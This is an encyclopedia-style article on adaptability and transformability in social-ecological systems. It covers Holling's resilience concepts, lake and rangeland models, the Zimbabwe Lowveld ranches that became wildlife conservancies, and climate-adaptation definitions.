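# Adaptability and transformability in social-ecological systems

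## Social-ecological systems, basins and thresholds

Adaptability is the capacity of people who live off an ecosystem, such as a fishing coast or a cattle range, to adjust to changing conditions so that the place keeps working as the same kind of system. Transformability is their capacity to deliberately turn it into a different kind. Both terms come from resilience research. *Resilience and Resource Management* (Brown and Williams, 2015) traces the idea of resilience from nineteenth-century materials science into ecology in the 1970s and then into the social sciences, where a research network called the Resilience Alliance promotes the study of people and nature together.

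The basic unit of study is the social-ecological system, which consists of people and the ecosystems they use. Researchers treat these as one system because each affects the other, as on a cattle range. Fire, and to some extent grazing animals, once kept many grasslands open. *Viewing Woody Plant Encroachment Through a Social–Ecological Lens* (2018) traces the spread of shrubs and trees over such land in the Americas, Africa and Australia mainly to the mid- to late 1800s, when overgrazing and the suppression of fire under European colonization changed how often the land burned. The shrubs cost ranchers money, ranchers change their herds in response, and the herds change the vegetation again. Anderies, Janssen and Walker (2002) built a mathematical model of this loop in *Grazing Management, Resilience, and the Dynamics of a Fire-driven Rangeland System*. In the model, fire, grazing or shrubs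 came to dominate the range depending on grazing pressure, and the ranchers' costs strongly influenced which of them did.

*A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience* (Walker, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) treats a social-ecological system as a distinct kind of thing, whose human and natural parts an observer can identify but cannot easily separate for analysis or management.

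### From speed of return to size of disturbance

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973), the founding text of the field, predates the phrase "social-ecological" and is mostly about fish, insects and trees. Holling argued that ecologists had inherited from physics a habit of studying systems close to equilibrium, where the mathematics is manageable, and so missed the events that mattered most.

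Holling's best evidence came from the Great Lakes. In Lake Michigan the yearly catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were close to extinction there. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Yet lampreys were still extremely scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling concluded that decades of fishing had reduced the stock's capacity to absorb shocks, without any obvious sign of trouble, and that some other unexpected event would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had never arrived. Herring in Lake Erie and whitefish in Lake Huron had crashed earlier, and neither recovered when fishing eased.

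Holling therefore separated two properties that ecologists had treated as one. In his 1973 usage, *stability* is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a more stable system returns faster and fluctuates less. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb change and still persist. A system can be high in one and low in the other. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on fir in eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare between outbreaks. Each outbreak destroyed much of the mature fir, leaving spruce and birch room that the fir would otherwise have taken. The forest fluctuated widely but kept all its species, so Holling classed it as very unstable and enormously resilient.

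Holling (1996) later renamed the pair in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. *Engineering resilience* is resistance to disturbance and speed of return near a single equilibrium, roughly what he had earlier called stability. *Ecological resilience* is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before different variables and processes take control of its behavior. The renaming gave "resilience" two meanings, which still confuses readers. Brown and Williams point out that much research on disaster recovery uses the word in something close to the engineering sense.

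A short equation shows how far the two can diverge. Let *x* be a system's distance from equilibrium, and let *r* and *T* be positive numbers:

dx/dt = −r · x · (1 − x²/T²)

When *x* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the disturbance dies away at the rate *r*, which measures engineering resilience. When *x* exceeds *T*, the bracket turns negative and the system moves away from its equilibrium, so *T* measures ecological resilience. A system with a large *r* and a small *T* looks healthy because it recovers quickly from ordinary disturbances, but a slightly larger disturbance pushes it past *T* and it does not return. Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, work with cubic equations of this type. They warn that recovery becomes slow when a disturbance has pushed a system almost to the point of no return, even if the same system recovers very fast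 from small disturbances. A manager who measures only recovery from small disturbances therefore learns little about *T*.

### A rangeland as a stability landscape

The equation has one variable, but describing a real place takes more. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, describe a rangeland by the amounts of grass, shrubs and livestock. These are its *state variables*, the quantities an observer uses to describe the system. Each combination of the three is a point in a three-dimensional space, and the rangeland is at one such point at any moment. Rain, prices and ranchers' decisions keep moving the point, while feedbacks tend to keep it inside a region called a *basin* (many authors say "regime"). This rangeland has two basins, one with much grass, few shrubs and plentiful livestock, and the other with little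 grass, many shrubs and few livestock.

The basins and the thresholds between them make up the *stability landscape*. Researchers usually draw it as a surface where the hollows are basins, the ridges between them are thresholds, and a ball marks the present state of the range.

Different feedbacks keep the rangeland in each basin. In the grassy basin, whatever grass the cattle leave becomes fuel, and fires thin the woody plants. In the shrubby basin, woody plants take the soil moisture, so little grass grows and there is little to burn. Holling's 1973 review cites a 17-year experiment by Glendening, who varied the intensity of grazing on such land. Once the trees were large and dense enough to use up most of the moisture, removing all the cattle did not bring the grass back, and someone had to remove the trees.

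Ludwig and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a model of competition between grass and woody plants. Grass declines as stocking rises, and it stays low when stocking returns to its old level. Popular accounts tend to omit that the grass in the model may slowly recover over a long enough period, so shrubland that looks permanent may be a phase that the system passes through very slowly. The difference matters little on a rancher's timescale. A move from one basin to another within the same landscape is a *regime shift*. In 2006, Walker and colleagues allowed for such slow recovery by calling some regime shifts "effectively irreversible", meaning that nobody can reverse them within a period that matters to society.

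How large a shock a rangeland can survive depends on things that change more slowly than rain or prices, such as its mix of grasses and the soil's capacity to hold water. Holling (1996) describes an example from the semiarid grasslands of east and south Africa. Wild herds once grazed them in intense bursts separated by periods of rest. The bursts favored deep-rooted, drought-tolerant grasses, while the rests favored grasses that grew faster but withered in dry years, so both kinds survived. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate stocking, which always favored the fast-growing grasses. The land became more productive for a while, but the hardy grasses dwindled and the soil lost some of its capacity to hold water. A drought that the old grassland would have absorbed could then cause shrubs to replace the grass.

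The share of hardy grasses is the *controlling variable* here, a usually slow-changing quantity that determines which basin the system is in. Strictly, a *threshold* is the level of a controlling variable at which the feedbacks change and the system moves toward another basin. The drought was only the shock. A Stockholm Resilience Centre brief on regime shifts describes this combination of a shock with slow underlying change as the usual pattern. Ludwig and colleagues compare it to a raft carrying a growing weight. People can walk about safely while the load is light, but the same steps capsize the raft once the load is heavy.

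A system can therefore change basins in two ways. A shock can push its state across the threshold, or the threshold can move until the same state lies in a different basin.

In 2006 Walker and colleagues proposed that three to five key variables account for the critical changes in most systems, and remarked that managers often watch the fast-changing ones. In *Drivers, “Slow” Variables, “Fast” Variables, Shocks, and Resilience*, Walker, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) complain that authors in this field use "driver", "variable" and "shock" in conflicting ways, partly because they have not settled whether people are part of the system.

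### Four aspects of resilience

Walker and colleagues (2004) define resilience as a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. In the landscape metaphor, this means the system stays in its basin. They divide resilience into four aspects.

- *Latitude* is the width of the basin: how far the grass can decline before the range loses its ability to recover.
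- *Resistance* is how hard it is to move the system at all. A deep, steep-sided basin takes a bigger push.
- *Precariousness* is how close the system now stands to a threshold, given the direction in which it is moving.
- *Panarchy* is the influence that larger and smaller systems have on the other three.

A system can do badly on one aspect and well on another. Human body temperature is very precarious, since its best level is close to a lethal one, but the body's regulating mechanisms make it highly resistant to change. Those mechanisms evolved in warm-blooded animals over about a hundred million years. Managed fisheries and farming regions have had far less time to develop anything similar, and Walker and colleagues expect them to cross thresholds much more often. They cite the many collapsed fisheries and salt-damaged farming districts as evidence.

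The picture of a ball in a hollow conveys panarchy less well than the other aspects, and lakes illustrate it better than rangelands do. Many lakes can be either clear or murky with algae. When farmers in the surrounding country spread fertilizer and manure, phosphorus gradually builds up in the watershed's soils, and the lake's clear-water basin shrinks while its murky basin widens. Someone who studied only the lake would see these basins change without seeing why.

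Resilience is not inherently good. In 2006 Walker and colleagues described harsh dictatorships and the desertified parts of the Sahel as very resilient. They also noted that one part of a society may want to stay in a basin that another part wants to leave.

### The adaptive cycle and nested scales

Resilience also rises and falls as a system ages. Holling described this with the *adaptive cycle*, which has four phases. In *growth*, resources are readily available, structure accumulates and resilience is high. In *conservation*, growth slows, the parts become more tightly connected, upkeep takes more of the resources, and the system becomes rigid. A disturbance then triggers *release*, in which the accumulated structure breaks up. During *reorganization*, the remnants recombine and new arrangements can become established before growth resumes.

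The budworm forest follows a similar cycle. Young fir grows into dense, mature stands. During a run of dry years, budworm multiply beyond the control of their predators and the old trees die. Seedlings and surviving birch and spruce then start the next forest. The growth and conservation phases are long and fairly predictable, while release and reorganization are much shorter and less predictable. The outcome of reorganization depends a good deal on what survives release, such as seeds and nutrients in a forest, or trust, savings and working institutions in a society. A society that loses too many of these can settle into lasting poverty.

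Such cycles are nested, as in households, villages and nations, or trees, patches and landscapes. Researchers call the nested set a panarchy, which is also the name of the fourth aspect of resilience. A larger, slower system can supply *memory* to a smaller one, as when a seed bank restores a burned patch or an old institution guides a village after a crisis. Small changes can also spread upward, which the literature calls a *revolt*. If every patch of a forest is the same age, fire or pests can spread across the whole landscape, whereas a mix of ages stops them.

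In his 1973 review, Holling reports an experiment by Huffaker that shows the value of such division. Huffaker kept predatory mites together with the mites they fed on. In small enclosures with free movement, the swings in their numbers grew wider. When he added barriers that slowed the mites, both species persisted. Holling attributed this to mites from elsewhere being able to recolonize any spot where the population had died out. Walker and colleagues generalized the idea in 2004, claiming that, other things equal, a system that loses resilience in small patches is better off than one that loses it across whole landscapes.

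### How far the picture can be trusted

The 2004 paper calls both the adaptive cycle and the stability landscape metaphors. The 2006 paper presents the cycle and panarchy as heuristics (aids to thought) and lists exceptions. For example, a bog can fill in and become a forest without a collapse phase, and an election can replace a government without destroying resources.

In 2004 Walker and colleagues also admitted that a stability landscape does not suit every system, and that even fewer systems allow one formal enough to measure latitude, resistance and precariousness. They recommend judging the aspects of resilience together and qualitatively. In 1973 Holling had proposed measuring resilience by the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim, but he conceded that researchers would seldom know enough about a system to do so. He also called his sample of cases "inevitably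 biased", since few systems had long records and some badly disturbed ones had recovered completely.

Evidence on the ecological side has grown since then. Brown and Williams list semiarid rangelands, shallow lakes, boreal forests and North Atlantic cod among the systems where field studies have documented more than one basin and abrupt shifts between them. Evidence on the social side is much weaker. Brown and Williams found that most studies of social systems use resilience only as a metaphor, and that hardly anyone had modeled transitions in societies mathematically. In 2006 Walker and colleagues left open whether societies have anything equivalent to the basins of a lake. The gap is awkward because adaptability and transformability depend mainly on people.

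*Adaptability*, also called adaptive capacity, is the capacity of the people in a system to manage its resilience. *Transformability* is their capacity to build a fundamentally new system once the existing one has become untenable for ecological, economic or social reasons. Walker and colleagues concede that the line between a changed system and a new one "can be fuzzy".

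## How the theory separates adapting from transforming

Walker and colleagues proposed in 2004 that adapting and transforming differ in whether the system can still be described with the same variables. Ranchers who clear the shrubs from a degraded rangeland and bring the grass back have adapted. They have moved the range into a different basin, but grass, shrubs and livestock are still the variables that describe it. They would have transformed it only if describing it required new variables, such as the number of tourists.

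This makes adaptability much broader than the everyday word suggests. In the 2004 paper, it covers widening a good basin, shrinking a bad one, moving a system across a threshold from one to the other, and even creating a new basin or eliminating an old one. Transformability begins where people define a new stability landscape by "introducing new components and ways of making a living", which changes the system's state variables and often its scale. Walker and colleagues expected people to need it when a bad basin has become so wide and deep that leaving or reshaping it is extremely difficult.

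### Two definitions that disagree

*Resilience thinking* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes adaptability from transformability differently than the 2004 paper does, although Walker and Carpenter co-wrote both. Its abstract treats adaptability as part of resilience and defines it as the capacity to adjust to outside pressures and internal processes so that the system keeps developing within its current basin. Transformability is the capacity to "cross thresholds into new development trajectories". Yet the paper's glossary keeps the 2004 criterion of a new stability landscape.

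The ranchers who brought the grass back crossed a threshold. By the 2004 definition they adapted, and by the 2010 abstract they transformed the range. Reading the abstract and the glossary together makes things worse, because the ranchers then did neither: they left their current basin, but they created no new kind of system. Only the clearest cases keep their category whichever definition one uses. Ranchers who stop shrubs from taking over in the first place adapt under both, and ranchers who give up cattle for tourism transform under both. (Climate researchers have definitions of their own, which turn on whether a system's fundamental attributes change.)

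### A lake as a worked example

A lake model shows exactly which actions change category. *Network resilience* (2020) gives a general equation for ecosystems that collapse at one level of pressure and recover only at a much lower one. With its three shape constants set to their simplest values, it becomes:

dX/dt = a − b · X + X²/(1 + X²)

*X* is the phosphorus in the water, *a* is the rate at which phosphorus flows in from farms and towns, and *b* is the rate at which outflow and settling remove it. The last term is recycling, mostly phosphorus that the mud on the lake bed releases back into the water. It is tiny in a clean lake, rises steeply as *X* grows, and levels off at 1. The numbers that follow are illustrative, use scaled units, and don't describe a particular lake.

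The lake is at rest when dX/dt is zero, which means that a = b · X − X²/(1 + X²). With *b* = 0.52, the right-hand side rises to a peak of about 0.074 as *X* grows from zero, dips to about 0.020, and then keeps rising. Any inflow between those two levels gives the lake three resting points. For an inflow of 0.05, they lie at *X* = 0.13, 0.58 and 1.31. The middle point is the edge between two basins. A lake that starts below 0.58 settles at 0.13 and is clear, while one that starts above 0.58 settles at 1.31 and is murky with algae.

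If the inflow *a* rises slowly from zero, the lake stays clear until *a* passes 0.074, when the clear basin disappears and the phosphorus climbs to the murky level. Lowering the inflow back to 0.07 does not clear the lake. The murky basin disappears, and the lake clears, only when the inflow falls below 0.020, nearly three-quarters lower than the level at which the lake turned murky. Inflow is the controlling variable, and 0.074 and 0.020 are its thresholds.

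Whether cutting inflow can clear a murky lake depends on *b*. With no inflow, a murky resting point must satisfy b · (1 + X²) = X, which has a solution only if *b* is 0.5 or less. At *b* = 0.45, a murky lake stays murky, at *X* = 1.60, even if every farm and town around it stops releasing phosphorus. Above *b* = 0.65, the peak and the dip vanish. A lake with *b* = 0.7 has a single basin, and its phosphorus rises and falls with the inflow along one path. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) calls lakes in these three ranges of *b*, from lowest to highest, irreversible, hysteretic and reversible. The labels describe only the response to reduced inflow, so an "irreversible" lake may still recover by other means.

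Real lakes can be just as hard to restore. In an entry for the Resilience Alliance's collection of such cases, Meyers describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a wastewater treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus from outside sources by 80 percent. Eight years later the lake still had oxygen-starved water, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. The equation understates this difficulty, since its recycling term depends only on the phosphorus now in the water and omits any that has built up in the sediment over decades of pollution.

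Managers who inherit the murky lake, with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.52, can clear it in several ways. They can bind the phosphorus chemically, which leaves the landscape unchanged but lets the lake clear by itself once *X* drops below 0.58. They can persuade farmers to cut the inflow to 0.015, which eliminates the murky basin. After the lake has cleared, the inflow can return to 0.05 and the water will stay clear. They can also flush the lake faster, because at an inflow of 0.05 the murky basin disappears once *b* exceeds about 0.55. Walker and colleagues used chemical binding and changes in farming as examples of adaptability.

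| What people do | What happens to the lake | 2004 definition | 2010 abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the inflow to a clear lake below 0.074 | It stays in the clear basin | Adaptability | Adaptability |
| Flush a clear lake faster, raising *b* to 0.7 | It stays clear and the murky basin disappears | Adaptability | Adaptability |
| Bind phosphorus in a murky lake until *X* is below 0.58 | It crosses into the clear basin | Adaptability | Transformability |
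| Cut the inflow to a murky lake below 0.020 | The murky basin disappears and the lake clears | Adaptability | Transformability |
| Flush a murky lake faster, raising *b* to 0.7 | The murky basin disappears and the lake clears | Adaptability | Transformability |
| Replace farming around the lake with a new way of making a living | The inflow may fall | Transformability | Transformability |

Flushing appears twice in the table. The engineering work is identical, but its category under the 2010 abstract depends on the state the lake started in. That seems a real weakness if the aim is to tell two human capacities apart. But the 2010 wording does reflect something residents care about. People who have lived beside a foul lake for thirty years would probably find it odd to hear its recovery called a mere adjustment.

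### A change that the equation cannot represent

The last row of the table differs from the others. Suppose the inflow falls from 0.05 to 0.015. Farmers may have spread less fertilizer, or they may have given up farming and opened guesthouses. Both changes appear in the equation only as a lower *a*. Phosphorus is the only state variable, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Representing the guesthouses requires a new model that includes visitors and incomes, and no value of *a*, *b* or *X* indicates when that model has become necessary. Applying the 2004 criterion therefore requires a judgment about the model that cannot be calculated within it.

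The criterion is hard to apply to lakes that fill with sediment. In 2004 Walker and colleagues noted that a third basin, dominated by rooted plants, can appear in these lakes. They described this as a change in the lake's stability landscape and did not call it a transformation. But the equation above never has more than two basins, and modeling the third requires a variable for the plants, like the one in the vegetation-algae model in *Network resilience*. Under a strict reading of the criterion, the lake has become a different kind of system unless plants were among the state variables from the start, in which case the old landscape has gained a basin.

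### Cattle ranches that became wildlife conservancies

Walker and colleagues' main example of transformation is the South East Lowveld of Zimbabwe, a semi-arid region of 45,000 square kilometers. *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems* (Abel, Cumming and Anderies, 2006) gives a more detailed history of the region. Large commercial cattle ranches started there in about 1912 and at first survived on government subsidies. The national commercial herd peaked in the mid-1970s. After independence in 1980, the state withdrew its support, beef became less and less profitable, and foot-and-mouth disease repeatedly disrupted exports. A long run of dry years began around the same time.

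Some landowners had been trying wildlife ranching and tourism as an alternative to cattle since 1960, and a 1975 law gave landowners full responsibility for the wild animals on their land and the income from them. When drought forced ranchers to sell their cattle at poor prices, new herds were too expensive to buy, so many turned to wildlife. They removed the livestock, took down the fences between properties, and joined as many as 27 ranches into conservancies of up to 3,500 square kilometers, which they managed together for tourism and hunting. Subsidies helped them restock with rhinoceros, elephant and buffalo. Ranchers who could not imagine the land without cattle sold their properties.

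Walker and colleagues name a severe drought in the early 1980s as the trigger, but Abel and colleagues, whose account is fuller, list droughts in 1983–84 and 1991–92 and treat the later one as the trigger. They also report that the region's beef herd had been shrinking since the early 1970s, so either drought probably hastened a change already under way.

Abel and colleagues sorted their cases by comparing each system's state variables, feedbacks and scale before and after a collapse. If all three stayed the same, the system had stayed in its basin. If the state variables stayed the same but the feedbacks or the scale changed, it had changed basins. If all three changed, it had transformed. The sheep country of western New South Wales in Australia stayed in its basin after the drought and price crash around 1900, even though half of the grazing leases passed to banks and pastoral companies.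 The Zimbabwean ranches transformed. Wildlife replaced cattle as a state variable, the feedbacks changed with it, and the scale changed as groups of ranches took over decisions that each ranch had once made alone.

Wildlife was arguably not a new variable, since wild animals lived on the ranches all along and enough of them survived the drought for their numbers to recover. An observer who had started with four variables (grass, shrubs, cattle and wildlife) would have seen the region move from a basin with many cattle and few wild animals to one with few cattle and many wild animals, which would count as adapting. One can redescribe any transformation as adaptation in this way, by adding the new variable to the original list.

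The best defense is probably to count only the shortest list of variables that explains how the system behaves, much like the three to five key variables that Walker and colleagues proposed in 2006. Someone explaining the economics of a Lowveld cattle ranch in 1955 could have left out wildlife and lost very little, but by the late 1990s an explanation of the conservancies without wildlife would have been useless. On this reading, a system transforms when the set of variables needed to explain it changes. Walker and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind in 2004 when they wrote that new variables may be "allowed to emerge". People can still disagree about how good an explanation has to be.

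### Identity as a list of things that must persist

Counting variables does not settle how much of a system can change before it counts as a different one. In 2005 Graeme Cumming and John Collier addressed this question for complex systems in general. Cumming, Barnes and colleagues (2005) then tried to make *system identity* something field researchers can check, in *An Exploratory Framework for the Empirical Measurement of Resilience*. They equate resilience with a system's ability to keep its identity, which they describe under four headings.

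- *Components* are the pieces of the system, such as forests, ranchers, logging firms or marketable goods.
- *Relationships* connect the pieces. Food webs, land tenure and trade are examples.
- *Continuity* is the system's ability to hold together through space and time. It depends on a kind of memory, which may consist of seed banks, customs, archives or old people.
- *Innovation* covers the sources of novelty, including biological and cultural diversity. It helps a system adjust, but it can also undermine the identity it was supposed to protect.

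A ranching system, for example, might consist of ranchers, livestock and the ranchers' harvesting of the livestock. The system loses its identity if any of the three disappears. Replacing sheep with goats might count only as an innovation, because all three remain in some form.

The fullest example comes from the southwestern Amazon, where Peru, Brazil and Bolivia meet and governments were paving a highway to the Pacific. Many people there lived by collecting rubber and Brazil nuts from standing forest. Cumming and colleagues described this way of life under the four headings, then proposed how much loss would mean it was no longer the same system. The thresholds were clearing about 25 percent of the forest and, for the collecting economy, rubber or Brazil-nut production falling to half its 1990 level. A relationship would have broken down if 30 percent of households in the reserves set aside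 for forest collecting violated the rule that caps clearing at 10 percent. Continuity would be in doubt if such a reserve lost a tenth of its people to migration within five years.

The next step is to imagine several futures and estimate how likely each one is to cross these levels. The region loses its identity in many respects if beef and milk stay profitable and cattle spread along the new road, but it may keep that identity if people find markets for new forest products. A higher probability of loss means that the present system is less resilient to the road.

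This clearly improves on an undefined "different kind of system", but it produces a third way of classifying the lake. Cumming and colleagues suggest that phosphorus shows where a shallow lake stands in relation to its clear and murky states, and that it would probably not be part of the lake's identity. A fall in *X* from 1.31 to 0.13 is then not enough to show whether the lake's identity has changed. The fall might restore a fishery that is essential to the lakeside town's identity, or it might change little besides how the lake looks. They accept that a change of basin changes identity only in some cases.

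The numbers are also less certain than they look. Cumming and colleagues call their choice of measures "highly subjective" and say they had not yet tested the framework rigorously. They expect the region to lose its identity completely only when many or all of the levels have been crossed, and they give no rule for intermediate cases, which probably include most real regions.

### Deliberate and forced transformation

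None of these tests depends on whether anyone wanted the change. A transformation is *deliberate* when people in the system choose to create a new system, and *forced* when outsiders or events impose it on them. Folke and colleagues ask society to explore deliberate transformation of systems that threaten the Earth's resilience, partly because they think change at small scales can support resilience at larger ones. In the strict sense, transformability is the capacity for deliberate transformation. But the examples of large-scale transformative change that Walker and colleagues gave in 2004 include mammals replacing reptiles as the dominant animals, which nobody chose.

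The word "transformation" can be used loosely. Walker and colleagues apply it to all four futures that local people and scientists drew up for the lake country of northern Wisconsin, calling them "plausible transformations". In one, terrorism in Chicago drives people north and government takes more control of natural resources. In another, an environmental problem reduces the population and the region slowly reorganizes around the initiatives of Native American tribes. Both changes would be forced, at least at first. In a third, a growing population settles its conflicts by assigning particular lakes and lands to particular uses. This change is deliberate, but it doesn't clearly involve a new state variable, so by the 2004 criterion it looks more like adaptation.

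The Lowveld ranchers' change was partly forced and partly chosen. Drought and prices pushed them out of cattle, but they chose wildlife and had decades of other people's trials to learn from. A later change on two wildlife ranches near the meeting of the Shashe and Limpopo rivers was much closer to entirely forced. According to Abel and colleagues, those ranches had been doing well. After 2001 the government settled 300 families from neighboring communal lands on the ranches' 470 square kilometers, giving each family 157 hectares. Abel and colleagues estimate that a household there needs about 500 hectares to live without outside help. The game fences came down, the government did not deliver the fencing, water and cattle dips it had planned, and drought struck in 2002–03. The settlers lost their livestock to starvation and disease, safari hunting stopped, and poachers depleted the remaining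 wildlife.

Abel and colleagues call this a failed reorganization, but they also class it as a transformation under their three-outcome test. The state variables changed from wildlife back to cattle, the feedbacks changed when the government stopped respecting freehold title, and the scale shrank from large ranches to small plots. A transformation therefore need not be a success, and a system can transform even when the people in it have very little transformability. This transformation was forced on the landowners, but the government chose it and exploited a real hunger for land that old inequalities in ownership had created.

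### Observer, scale and time span

Such cases invite the objection that whether a system has transformed depends on how someone describes it. The Zimbabwean example supports this objection, because even researchers who worked together classified it differently. Abel and colleagues classed the resettlement as a transformation, while Walker and colleagues, in the same journal issue, used southeast Zimbabwe as their example of a reorganization from which no new structure emerged.

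Whether a change counts as adapting or transforming also depends on how detailed the description of the system is. If replacing sheep with goats leaves a ranch's identity intact, someone could say the same about replacing cattle with antelope, since landowners still make a living from large grazing animals. The ranches also changed in other ways, since tourism is a different business from selling beef and the conservancies pooled land that families had once managed separately, but the two sides would disagree about how much those differences matter.

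The choice of time span can also hide a transformation. Anyone comparing the Shashe-Limpopo ranches in 1975 and 2002 would find cattle on both dates and might conclude that little had happened, although the land had gone from cattle to wildlife and back. Whether a change looks like a transformation also depends on scale. When one ranch changes from cattle to wildlife, its owner has a new livelihood, but a national planner may see a farming sector making an ordinary adjustment to drought.

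The history of Aboriginal people in western New South Wales is the hardest case to classify. Colonists brought diseases that killed much of the population, and then occupied the land. After the gold discoveries of 1851 drew away the colonists' workers, Aboriginal people returned to their tribal lands, where they hunted, held ceremonies and worked on the sheep stations for about eighty years. During the Depression of the 1930s, the authorities moved them to reserves and missions. Abel and colleagues count two transformations, because sheep numbers and station jobs became state variables in the first, and public servants and churches did in the second. They also argue that cultural memory allowed the Aboriginal system to survive colonization "as a recognizable system". The system therefore transformed twice if it is defined by its state variables, but survived, badly damaged, if it is defined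 by its people's culture.

Cumming and colleagues reply that some subjectivity is unavoidable in any study of a real place, but that analysts should state their criteria before the change takes place, so that nobody can adjust them afterward to fit the outcome. These criteria include the boundaries, the time horizon, the parts of identity and the levels of loss. Ideally, the people who live in the system choose them in workshops. For example, an analyst who had written in 1975 that the Lowveld would lose its identity if cattle disappeared from most ranches could not later present the conservancies as a minor innovation.

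Written criteria do much less to settle disagreement among people who would have written different ones. In the Lowveld, a growing population farmed for subsistence on communal lands beside the commercial ranches, under rules that separated the two kinds of land from 1911 onward. In practice, the communal farmers never gained the rights over wildlife that made the conservancies profitable. A workshop of ranch owners in the 1990s would have reported a new system, but communal farmers could reasonably have reported the old one, because they still had the same land shortage and dependence on food aid.

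## Incremental and transformational adaptation in climate research

Climate researchers drew a similar distinction for the more practical purpose of deciding when adjusting to a changing climate is no longer enough. *Transformational adaptation when incremental adaptations to climate change are insufficient* (Kates, Travis and Wilbanks, 2012) describes *incremental adaptation* as doing slightly more of what societies have always done to cope with storms, droughts and floods, such as raising a levee or planting a hardier crop variety. Most adaptations proposed at the time were incremental. A panel of the US National Research Council had listed 314 possible adaptations, and as far as Kates and colleagues could tell, people somewhere in the United States had already tried all but 16 of them.

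### Three classes and two conditions

Kates and colleagues call an adaptation *transformational* if it is much larger in scale or intensity than earlier measures, if it is new to a region or resource system, or if it transforms a place or moves an activity elsewhere.

Their example of scale comes from southern Niger, where drought and a growing population had thinned the woodlands. Old tree roots under the fields kept sending up shoots, which farmers treated as weeds. In the 1980s some farmers began to select some of the shoots, prune them and let them grow. The trees gave them food, fodder and fuel, and sheltered the crops from wind. So many others did the same that satellite images now show a green belt of about 5 million hectares. Each farm made only a small change, and the farmers were not trying to adapt to climate change.

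A measure can be new to a region even if it is old elsewhere. Farmers in rich countries have long been able to insure crops against bad weather, but such insurance was new in Kenya, Malawi and Ethiopia, where pilot schemes tied it to a weather index. A project to breed drought-tolerant maize for five African countries also counts as new, although plant breeders had worked on drought there before. Kates and colleagues consider it new because of its breeding methods, its mix of public and private partners, and its promise of royalty-free seed for 25 years.

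The third class includes moving whole villages, which some Alaskan communities may have to do because their coasts and riverbanks are eroding. The Netherlands combines all three classes. The Dutch built and raised levees for centuries. Under the Room for the River program, they now also deepen channels, move some levees inland and let some reclaimed land flood.

Two conditions make transformational adaptation necessary. Some places, such as low-lying islands or the crowded, poor delta of Bangladesh, are so vulnerable that even modest climate change could overwhelm them. Elsewhere, climate change may be so severe that even robust systems fail, because warming exceeds the likely range, a region warms much faster than the globe, or part of the climate system passes a tipping point.

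These conditions help planners identify where transformation may be needed, but not the level of vulnerability or warming at which to act. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, comes closer to a decision rule. A movable barrier has protected the city since 1984. For the first 25 years, the plan only maintains and adjusts the existing defenses, and it then enlarges and replaces them. It leaves the biggest choices, including building a new barrier at another site or moving development off the floodplain, until after 2060, when planners will know more about sea level rise. Other flood planners have been vaguer. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, a review of such staged plans, found agreement that cities must eventually switch from incremental to transformational strategies, but little thought about how to do so.

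### What has to change

Scale is the least convincing of the three classes. Kates and colleagues say that extensive sea walls are probably transformational if they are larger than any traditionally built in the area and fundamentally change how people use the coast, but probably not if they only protect existing land uses. That exception undermines the class. In California, a one-meter rise in sea level threatens about $100 billion of property, and the coastal works to protect it would cost an estimated $14 billion, plus $1.4 billion a year. Works of that size could qualify by scale even if the people they protect lived as before and the coast kept its system identity. A higher Thames barrier raises the same difficulty, although Kates and colleagues list it among the transformative options.

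Mark Pelling, a geographer, avoids the problem in his 2011 book *Adaptation to Climate Change* by sorting responses by their effect on political arrangements. His lowest level is *resilience*, in which people use better technology and management to keep existing functions going. In *transition*, they exercise rights they already hold, or make authorities carry out neglected duties, and so change governance bit by bit. *Transformation* changes the political and economic order that made some people vulnerable. By this standard, building a taller wall is resilience, whatever its height. Residents who use existing law to force a council to protect their district have achieved a transition, and a land reform that gives poor families somewhere to live outside the floodplain could be a transformation. *What is equitable resilience?* likewise quotes the view that transformation "foregrounds questions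 of power and preference".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has stayed closer to the language of systems. Its Fifth Assessment Report, as quoted in WRI's *What Is the Role for Transformation in Adaptation?*, called an adaptation transformational if it changed a system's "fundamental attributes" and came "in response to climate and its effects". In the Sixth Assessment's definition, given in the IPCC's *Glossary*, the system is now a "social-ecological system" and the adaptation now comes "in anticipation of climate change and its impacts".

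Read literally, the second change excludes a town that moves after a flood, whereas Kates and colleagues include responses made during or after the damage. It also excludes the farmers in Niger, who did not act in anticipation. These exclusions may be the result of careless drafting. In *Concepts, approaches and examples of Transformational adaptation*, Nalau, Eriksen and colleagues present another wording from the Sixth Assessment, which requires only significant changes in structure or function "that go beyond adjusting existing practices", not foresight.

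Following Park and colleagues (2012), the IPCC defines incremental adaptation as adaptation that maintains "the essence and integrity of a system or process at a given ...". Because this definition depends on scale, the same measure can be incremental for a nation and transformational for a village. The IPCC also accepts that incremental adaptations can add up to a transformation. Kates and colleagues, citing Park's work, give the example of Australian winemakers, whose gradual responses to warming may look transformational in retrospect.

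The Seventh Assessment is still in preparation. Meanwhile, Biesbroek, Engbersen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert agreement on key elements of transformational adaptation to climate risks*, surveyed researchers and practitioners in three rounds to look for a common definition. In the first round, 99 experts rated the relevance of 27 proposed elements. In the second, 64 of them rated the disputed elements again after reading a summary of the others' reasons. An element passed if at least 70 percent of the experts gave it one of the top three scores and their ratings were sufficiently close.

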